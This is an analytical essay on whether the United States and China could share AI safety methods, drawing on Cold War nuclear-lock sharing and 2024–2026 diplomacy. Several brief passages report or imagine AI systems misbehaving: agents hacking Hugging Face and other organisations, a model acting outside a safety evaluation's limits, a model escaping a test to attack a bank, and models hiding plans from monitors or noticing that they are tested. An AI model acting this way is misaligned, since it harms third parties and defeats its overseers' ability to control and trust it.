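A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs partly because it kept many weapons at allied bases in Europe, sometimes with very few American guards. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured those bases in 1960 and pressed for a lock. President Kennedy ordered PALs for these weapons in 1962.

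An environmental sensing device guards against accidents by keeping a weapon from arming until sensors detect the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a lorry doesn't meet those conditions, so it should not explode.

The first PALs were basically combination locks, and a good engineer who heard the idea could design one. Advanced PALs use longer codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers also bury them inside the warhead so that a thief cannot wire around them. Similarly, a basic sensing device might check for a single jolt, while an advanced one checks for the whole sequence of events in a particular missile's flight. Explaining an advanced device in detail therefore also means explaining part of the weapon.

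### Why familiarity between engineers might matter

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, published in 2024, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used interviews and archives to study four cases:

| Country | Period | Technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

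Ding attributes the pattern to the complexity of the technology. A country can share a simple lock by describing the idea, and the recipient's engineers can work out how to build it. An advanced lock also requires tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together. Because an advanced lock is part of the weapon, engineers on each side have to discuss it without revealing their own secrets. Engineers who know each other's methods can do this with hints, but strangers need more explanation, which may reveal how a warhead works. Ding therefore expects complex safety technology to pass only between countries whose engineers already have regular contact.

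The competing explanation is that governments share safety technology when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and domestic politics allows it. If Ding is right, American and Chinese AI engineers should get to know each other now, before either country needs help. But those contacts may make little difference once Congress objects if politics is what decides.

### A speech after the missile crisis

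In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks on American nuclear weapons in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. The Kennedy administration wanted Soviet officials to hear about them. McNaughton shared no hardware or drawings, but Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, later said that once someone had the concept, "a 12-year-old could comprehend the mechanics within minutes".

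This case is the best evidence against a purely political explanation, because US-Soviet relations were very poor at the time. But the United States gave up almost nothing by making a speech, and the Soviet Union did not have to do anything in return. Soviet officials could ignore the speech if they suspected a trick, or build a lock without American parts if they liked the idea.

RAND credits the success with the Soviet Union to earlier contact between experts, an explanation that does not fit 1962 very well. Some scientists from the two countries had met at conferences, but those from the weapons laboratories first worked together in 1988, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

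### Measuring each other's explosions

A dispute over how to measure nuclear tests brought the weapons scientists together. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan had said that existing long-distance methods could not show whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

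The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a system with an electrical cable that runs within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb. As the blast spreads, it crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet experts preferred to record the earth's tremors from many miles away, the Los Angeles Times (1987) explained.

The two governments agreed to try both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each country set off one bomb at its own test site, the United States in Nevada in August and the Soviet Union near Semipalatinsk, in Central Asia, in September. Both teams measured both explosions. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the US government said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the comparison helped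 the two sides agree on a verification procedure, and the treaty was in force by 1990.

Each side had to let the other's specialists work at some of its most secret sites, but neither had to hand over a safety device or a bomb design. By the time of the Nevada explosion, Soviet and American technicians had been working there together for four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, not the monitoring methods. He may have judged the project favorably because he enjoyed it, but these contacts did lead to further work.

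### Hints for Russian engineers

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the US government feared that thieves or other governments might get Soviet nuclear weapons. In December 1994, the United States and Russia signed an agreement for their weapons laboratories to exchange methods of keeping warheads safe and secure.

One project helped Russian engineers build TOBOS, an automatic system that tracks the location and condition of warheads. TOBOS connects to the warheads, so the Americans had to give useful advice without describing their own weapons. Often they did this by telling the Russians when they knew a design would fail, without revealing what had worked in the United States. Participants said in interviews that this was possible because they knew each other well from earlier projects.

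Russia also had secrets to protect. Measurements of a warhead's plutonium can reveal its age, mass and composition, and Russian law restricted some of this information. So the two sides designed instruments that would display only a yes or no for each agreed question. The agreement lapsed in the mid-2000s, after relations worsened and costs rose.

Ding's theory fits this case well, but so does the rival explanation. Washington feared loose warheads, and Russia's laboratories were desperately short of money. The two countries were also technical equals. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the American laboratories' work with Russia and China, counts 1,054 American nuclear tests and 715 Soviet ones, but only about 45 Chinese ones, in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Russia would therefore have learned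 less from a leak than China would have.

### Pakistan and the kill switch

US officials debated sharing security methods with Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, many US government experts wanted to offer permissive action links (PALs) because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Other officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the technology. According to Dawn, the Bush administration decided that it could not legally share PALs and gave less sensitive help, such as helicopters and night-vision goggles.

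Pakistan might have turned PALs down in any case, because its officials suspected that an American lock could contain a secret "kill switch" for disabling their weapons. They could have avoided that danger by building their own lock from a general description instead of trusting the makers of a finished device.

This case does little to settle which explanation is right, because any of several factors could have been enough to stop the transfer. Weapons engineers from the two countries had no history of working together, there were legal obstacles, the two countries strongly distrusted each other, and US officials worried about risk compensation.

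### Why China went without

China asked for help at least twice. In the early 1980s it allowed Agnew, who had left Los Alamos, to visit its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Chinese specialists asked him for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This reason looks weak. The treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state. It also forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone, but explaining how a PAL works does not transfer a weapon.

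In the early 1990s, Chinese scientists asked for help with older types of PAL, according to Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos employee who visited Chinese nuclear sites. They had good reason to want better safety technology. Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that China relied more on careful handling than on design to keep its warheads safe. An accident that set off a warhead's conventional explosive at a single point could apparently cause a nuclear explosion.

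Some of the evidence supports Ding. US officials were reportedly unsure how to discuss their current PALs without revealing too much about American weapons, and the *New York Times* reported that the Clinton administration did not share the technology because of the same fear. Ding also writes that up to 1999 the two sides "were still trying to speak the same language". Clyde Layne of Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, said that Chinese scientists had confused PALs with a different technique.

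But Ding's theory does not explain why Washington refused to help with the older PALs, which were simple locks of the kind McNaughton had publicly described in 1962. The United States could have repeated that description to China without American and Chinese engineers having known each other for long.

The lack of contact also had political causes. Chinese and American weapons scientists had begun meeting in the early 1980s, several years before Soviet and American weapons scientists worked together. In October 1994, Hecker's Chinese hosts told him they were particularly interested in working on weapons safety, and he recommended including it in a new exchange programme. But the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies oversaw it. As a result, Hecker says, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built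 with China's weapons scientists.

The United States had reason to be cautious. During the week Hecker's group spent at the Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang, China tested a design that would later help it put several warheads on one missile. China's final series of tests, which ended in 1996, produced smaller and lighter warheads as well as safer ones, so joint work on their safety would have been hard to separate from work on their military value.

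The programme went ahead within its narrow limits. In June 1998, for example, American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating ways to guard and track nuclear material.

An espionage scandal then ended this cooperation. In 1995, an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. A House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen the designs of the most advanced American warheads. That March, the government announced that Los Alamos had dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with passing secrets to China, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

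A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained warhead secrets by spying, but had probably used them to inform its own designs, not to copy American ones. The panel also said that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for safety. The exchange programme held its first workshops in 1996, so it cannot have been the source of what the informant revealed in 1995. Earlier visits might have been the source, although Hecker says nobody has proved the claims of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

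China broke off contact with the US weapons laboratories after the Cox Report. When the Bush administration tried to restart it, General Qian Shaojun, the head of China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". In this case the Chinese side was worried about its reputation rather than sabotage. Hecker heard that even the friends and families of leading Chinese weapons scientists seemed to believe the scientists had stolen their achievements.

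Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes lasted longer. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive materials, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Official work on nuclear security has since stalled, according to NTI (2026), a Washington non-profit, but experts from both countries met at the centre in an unofficial capacity in July 2026.

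Politics explains the China case better than tacit knowledge does, at least for simple locks. Hecker is not neutral, because he campaigned for the exchanges, but Russia's experience with China supports his view. Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020, so a government that wanted close contact with Chinese weapons scientists could have it. Ding may still be right about advanced locks, but the United States and China never got far enough with them to find out.

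### Which alignment techniques resemble a simple lock?

The closest thing in AI to an early PAL is probably a rule requiring an AI agent to get a person's approval before certain actions, such as deleting files or spending money. Ordinary software around the model can enforce the rule. An engineer could describe it in a short talk, and a Chinese company could build its own version without learning anything about an American model.

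Most alignment techniques have one part that is easy to describe and another that depends on the model:

| Technique | What a talk or paper can pass on | What takes experience with a particular model |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | The principles themselves | Getting the model to follow them in unusual cases |
| Training on human preferences | The three steps and the formula | Choosing the data and finding out why a training run failed |
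| Monitoring a model's reasoning | The monitor's design | Making sure that the model does not learn to hide its plans |
| Interpretability | The general method | Working out what the patterns inside this model mean |
| Tests for deception | The design of the test | Telling whether this model has noticed that it is in a test |

The parts in the last column resemble an advanced PAL, and they are where Ding's argument applies best to AI. A Chinese engineer who wants help with them may have to describe how their company trained its model, and an American who helps will draw on private experience.

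The Americans' way of advising Russian engineers might also work for AI. An engineer at a US laboratory could say that an approach will fail without explaining what the laboratory does instead. But even that warning could spare a Chinese laboratory a failed training run, saving computing power that US export controls are meant to keep scarce.

American and Chinese AI are only months apart, so the two countries today look more like the United States and Russia in 1994 than the United States and China did then. Each side has less to learn from a leak than China had in 1994.

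### Where the analogy fails

In 1962 the United States had a working lock for nuclear weapons, the permissive action link (PAL), and anyone could test it by entering a wrong code. No alignment technique is as reliable or as easy to check. American and Chinese engineers working together on alignment would mostly face unsolved problems, so their work would be more like the joint US-Soviet measurements of nuclear tests in 1988 than the speech about PALs.

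PALs and alignment techniques also address different problems. A PAL stops the wrong person from using a weapon, so it is more like the security that protects a model's weights from thieves. Alignment techniques are for systems that might do something their rightful owners did not intend. Training on human preferences, one such technique, also makes a model more useful, whereas a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful.

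Nuclear weapons designers worked in secret, but AI researchers publish much of what they do. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the consultancy Concordia AI, cited in a Jewish World Review column. Researchers in the two countries read each other's papers, so they are unlikely to misunderstand each other as badly as the engineers who discussed PALs.

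Finally, governments controlled both nuclear weapons and the permissive action links (PALs) that locked them. The US government could describe a PAL to the Soviet Union without asking a company, but Claude's filters and the records of OpenAI's failed training runs belong to companies that may refuse to share them.

But private organisations can sometimes move before governments. In September 1987, American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set off chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk with Soviet colleagues to study how to detect nuclear tests, a year before the official experiment there. They later planned similar measurements in Nevada with up to 15 tons of TNT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*. Neither side needed a nuclear weapon for this work, and American and Chinese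 researchers can similarly practise joint testing on models whose weights are already public.

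## What have the two governments agreed, and what stops them going further?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed in writing to discuss AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither had publicly promised to share any safety method. The closest either had come was in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing models.

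### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese government described an "in-depth, professional and constructive exchange of views" on risks and governance, and said the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The meeting led to no joint statement or concrete decisions, according to an article on China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong.

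That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts, but neither offered the other a way to check compliance. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists the affirmation as a sign of progress. It is still the most specific statement about AI that both governments have put in writing, but it changed little for the United States, which had already adopted the policy in 2022.

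After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The leaders did not formalise the idea at the time (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

Bessent promised more than the Chinese spokesman did. He said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, Lawder reported. Bessent said Washington would "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then take them to the rest of the world, so he was not describing an exchange between equals. Neither government has published such a protocol.

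### Two versions of the September agreement

On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes the passages on AI from both texts:

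| | White House fact sheet | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The two countries "established" the US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" the China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
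| Alerts | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). An official who took the American term literally might report only accidents with the most advanced systems.

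Neither passage mentions tests, safeguards or research. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs.

### The plan to exchange testing practices

On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", along with practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* quotes the speech, in which he also warned that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

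Unlike his promise in May, this plan was for both countries to share knowledge with each other. But only one government had said it expected this, and China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing among its subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). "Best practices" could also mean anything from a list of things to test for to detailed advice on how to draw out a model's hacking skills.

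Neither government had announced such an exchange by 5 December. As of 17 November, they had still not given a date for that month's round of the dialogue. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a regional summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent had said this meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the November round. Officials may also have compared testing practices in private.

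The main AI news from Shenzhen was a promise that Bessent described on CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

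BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but doesn't say what these are.

### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but according to EconoTimes, the governments have not explained who will staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

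Two incidents in 2026 show why the second gap is hard to fill. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies are American, but Hugging Face also hosts Chinese models, and its chief executive said that it had defended itself with one. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation. Neither government has said whether it would have to report such an incident.

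Sending an alert can also expose sensitive information. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, considers this kind of mistake a serious danger. But the warning would reveal what the model can do and that an American laboratory had lost control of it. Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

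Companies will usually know about an accident before their government does. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector involvement, which he considered key. He thinks the two countries could easily set up a notification system, but questions whether they would use it effectively.

US officials have failed to reach their Chinese counterparts in past crises. In 1999, they could not get through after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from the US defense secretary after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about a channel for AI incidents. He argues that it would not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He recommends that the two governments name contacts and agree on classes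 of incident in advance.

### Why Washington holds back

Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, is also determined to keep China behind. In May he called the American lead "of utmost importance". After Shenzhen he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using for cyberattacks. An official with this view could still share a safety method if they were sure it added little to a model's abilities, but the measurements of that effect are poor.

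Accusations of spying have made contact riskier for politicians. On 8 September, 12 days before Bessent met He Lifeng, three US agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after the *New York Times* reported an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had leaked. Bessent said the subject did not come up when the presidents met. But a proposal to let Chinese engineers into an American laboratory would have been hard to defend in Washington that month.

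Congress could make cooperation harder still. A president can talk to Beijing without a vote in Congress, but Congress can refuse to fund joint work, as it did with NASA. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban Americans from doing AI research with Chinese organisations, but it has not become law. In November 2026, senators were asking for tighter controls on chips, and House Democrats were investigating how Nvidia's chips reached China. The Democrats won Congress in that month's elections, so they will soon have more power to pursue the matter, but nothing suggests that they will press Trump to share more with China.

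Trump has publicly rejected international rules on AI. In September he told the United Nations that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later, before his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Within hours Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control" (both statements appear in Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In Shenzhen Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews (2026), *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*.

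Trump objects mainly to rules that might slow American companies, so his reluctance is a bigger obstacle to joint limits on AI than to sharing safety methods. Exchanging advice on testing, for example, requires no new rules. His administration reviews advanced models before their release, under a scheme the German Marshall Fund calls nominally voluntary, so it has testing practices it could describe to Beijing.

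### Why Beijing is suspicious

According to an article on China-US Focus, Washington talks with China while suppressing it, which makes China less willing to cooperate. Easier access to chips was one of Xi's main requests in September, but the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

American warnings about AI don't necessarily reassure Chinese officials. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Chinese leaders and state-backed media called such warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Trump made the opposite accusation, dismissing fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

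Some other countries support China's view. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

China has taken part in the talks despite this suspicion, which gives its officials a reason to say little. If they explained how a Chinese model had failed a test, American officials could use the explanation to justify a ban. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) calls for the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Commerce also runs the American institute that tests models, so the institute's staff might both write these assessments and take part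 in the exchange with China.

Some American arguments for dialogue would confirm Beijing's fears. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and what its weaknesses are. She asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand those vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (quoted in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was trying to persuade sceptical Americans, but her remarks would also give Chinese officials good reason to bring fewer engineers to the next meeting.

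### Who speaks for each side?

The officials running the talks have changed over time. In 2024, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while several Chinese ministries and regulators supported the Chinese delegation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American delegation wanted to manage security risks, while China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks.

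Economic officials now lead the talks on both sides. Bessent runs the US Treasury, and China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place within the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times reported. These officials meet often and have the authority to make deals. But the Treasury does not test AI models, so to exchange testing practices Bessent would need experts from the US Commerce Department's CAISI. Their boss is Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, with whom Bessent has disagreed about chips. Bessent now plays down the dispute and says all officials are "committed to following President Trump's instructions", though Trump's statements about guardrails make those instructions hard to predict.

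China's Commerce Ministry does not test models either. Much of the government's testing knowledge is in the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, and companies hold the rest. MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts, and they partly blame the poor progress in Geneva on the failure to do so. No company has a formal place in the dialogue, so the officials taking part may have no method to share unless a company gives them one.

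### Do they mean the same thing by "safety"?

Remler argues that China's system of AI rules is "not about safety in the Western sense" but a tool of political control. Siddiqui and colleagues tested how far the two countries' ideas really differ by reading what each tells its own people. (Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises unofficial talks between scientists from China and the West.)

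The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations because a government may tell foreigners something different. Bilingual researchers read the texts line by line and picked out 430 quotes, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They labelled each quote with the risk or type of policy it discussed, using a list adapted from Georgetown University. Two of them then separately judged how well the countries agreed on each subject and settled their own differences by discussion.

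"Strong" overlap means that most or all of the material agreed, and "weak" means that most of it pointed to different views:

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, academics and officials together |
| Moderate | Systems fail in unusual conditions; bias; nobody understands a model's inner workings; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models; attacking them to find faults; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
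| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The testing that Bessent wants to discuss falls in the middle row. Both countries require or encourage tests before release, but they test for different things. The tests described in American documents check whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon. CAICT had a test on hazardous chemicals, but at first classed it as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese tester might therefore pass a model that refuses to name a banned chemical without checking whether it could still guide someone through making it, as an American tester would want to do.

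A 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more in American ones. Both sides worried about the theft of model weights. The researchers therefore suggest that the governments discuss tests for dangerous abilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state groups, while standards bodies deal with the reliability of ordinary products.

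The study's account of the United States is out of date. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotes, many of them from an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. China's position has also changed, and a largely Chinese group now lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks. The ratings are judgements that the researchers reached by consensus, and they did not formally measure how often they agreed at first. They also note that common ground on a subject doesn't make it the most valuable one to discuss.

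Even so, the results suggest that Remler's claim is too broad. Chinese rules do serve political control, but Chinese documents also discuss reliability, stolen model weights and malicious code in terms familiar to American engineers.

### The case for and against talking

Sceptics doubt that talks can reduce the dangers they worry about most. Remler is mainly worried about what the Chinese Communist Party will do with AI deliberately, such as spying, censorship and cyberattacks. Alignment techniques offer no protection against this, and a model that obeys its owners more reliably might make it worse. None of Remler's six recommendations involves talking to Beijing. He would rather the State Department met allies every month to share what they know about Chinese AI. The German Marshall Fund says that recent engagement with China has yielded "little other than frustration", although it still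 favours building channels. Harjani expects the dialogue to do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

The defenders are thinking mostly of accidents and of criminals, whom neither government controls. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposes narrow exchanges, including technical ones on how to evaluate AI safety. CISS would begin with misuse by non-state groups, as Bessent suggested in May. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange technical practices without negotiating, and would keep chip controls and access to American models off the agenda. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though distrust might hinder this. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly,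 Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency happens.

Remler and the defenders could both be right, he about the party's intentions and they that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of a model the party wanted to control. They disagree more sharply about whether the talks would carry any risk. A list of things to test for would give China very little, but the risk grows if officials run out of harmless subjects and feel pressure to show results.

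It is also uncertain whether the dialogue would survive a crisis. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find encouragement in the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Yet an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, and China called off the meetings in 2022 over Taiwan. The meetings had resumed by April 2024.

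## Which arrangements could work between states that do not trust each other?

The United States and China could also exchange safety methods outside the government dialogue. The proposals below run roughly from the least to the most demanding. Deterrence by threatened sabotage comes last, although it needs no agreement.

### Publishing without asking for anything back

A US laboratory with a new alignment technique could test how much the technique improves a model's general abilities and, if the improvement is small, publish the paper and code for Chinese engineers to use if they choose. The laboratory would reveal only what it publishes, and China would not have to disclose anything or make commitments that it could break.

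If sharing an American alignment technique makes Chinese systems less likely to cause a disaster abroad, Americans benefit even if China shares nothing in return. This matters because the obvious objection to sharing is that Chinese laboratories could use every American method and keep their own secret. Sheehan adds that future breakthroughs in testing and safety may well come from China, whose researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power.

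Alignment techniques shared through publication would stay shared even if the two governments quarrelled, because nobody can withdraw a paper that engineers have already read. For the same reason, publication is a bad way to share a method that turns out to be dangerous. Published papers also leave out the practical advice that many alignment techniques depend on.

### Acting in parallel and comparing notes

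Sheehan calls his own proposal "AI safety in parallel". It would run as a cycle:

1. Each government sets its own rules on testing and safeguards because it thinks they serve its own security.
2. Officials and experts from both countries meet and describe the new dangers they have noticed, and how they detect and reduce them.
3. Each side goes home and adopts whatever it finds useful, without waiting for the other.

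MacCarthy and Schonander support this approach and suggest each side might also promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happens. They see the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but each already had its own reasons for the policy.

Each side can choose how much detail to share. For example, the United States could learn from China's system of compulsory registration and testing, in which experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan thinks China built this system without dramatically slowing innovation.

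Officials might exaggerate how carefully their developers test, hoping the other side will relax. Sheehan thinks such a bluff is hard to keep up, because technical conversations often reveal whether people have thought seriously about a risk. The meetings are meant to build confidence in the other side's understanding, not in its intentions, and a government that understands a risk can still ignore it.

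Some specialists want more ambitious agreements. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, suggests agreeing on red lines, for example on AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that both ideas are too much to expect from the next phase of talks, and that red lines might come after confidence has gradually built up.

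Sheehan admits that parallel action may not be enough. One possible reason, based on the race models, is that a state that considers only its own interests spends too little on safety when accidents can cross borders. But the arrangement would survive a diplomatic rupture fairly well, because each country would keep the rules it had adopted for its own sake even though the meetings would stop.

### Shared protocols and incident reports

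RAND would rather the two countries discussed how to manage AI risks than how to build safer models. They could start by comparing the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST with the AI Risk Management System from a Chinese industry alliance. They could then agree on red lines and on "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to apply a certain safeguard if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Finally, they could define what counts as an incident and report incidents through the channel they agreed on in September.

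Such a channel would have carried reports of several incidents in 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations in July, according to the German Marshall Fund.

An incident report can expose a developer's secrets, whereas a protocol reveals very little. A government could protect those secrets and avoid embarrassment by not reporting an incident. It could not easily hide an accident with foreign victims, but an accident inside a closed laboratory might stay secret permanently. Reports would therefore be least reliable on near misses, from which the other country's engineers might learn the most.

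It is unclear whether an agreed list of procedures would make any model safer. RAND supports such talks partly because they would build contacts, and it sees no need to wait for China to set up an official AI safety institute. If relations collapsed, developers could keep using the protocols, but the reports would probably stop when each government had the most reason to suspect the other.

### Exchange through a go-between

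A third party could help two governments that do not want to deal with each other directly. Suppose an American institute and a Chinese one each sent Singapore a test for deception in AI models. Staff in Singapore could run both tests on the same open-weight models and tell each institute which faults its test had missed, without revealing the other's questions. Either institute could submit a weak test and still learn from the better one, but the staff would notice the difference in quality.

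Singapore wants this kind of role. Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics* describes its ambition to be a "trusted hub". Singapore hosted the meeting that led to the Singapore Consensus while the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other.

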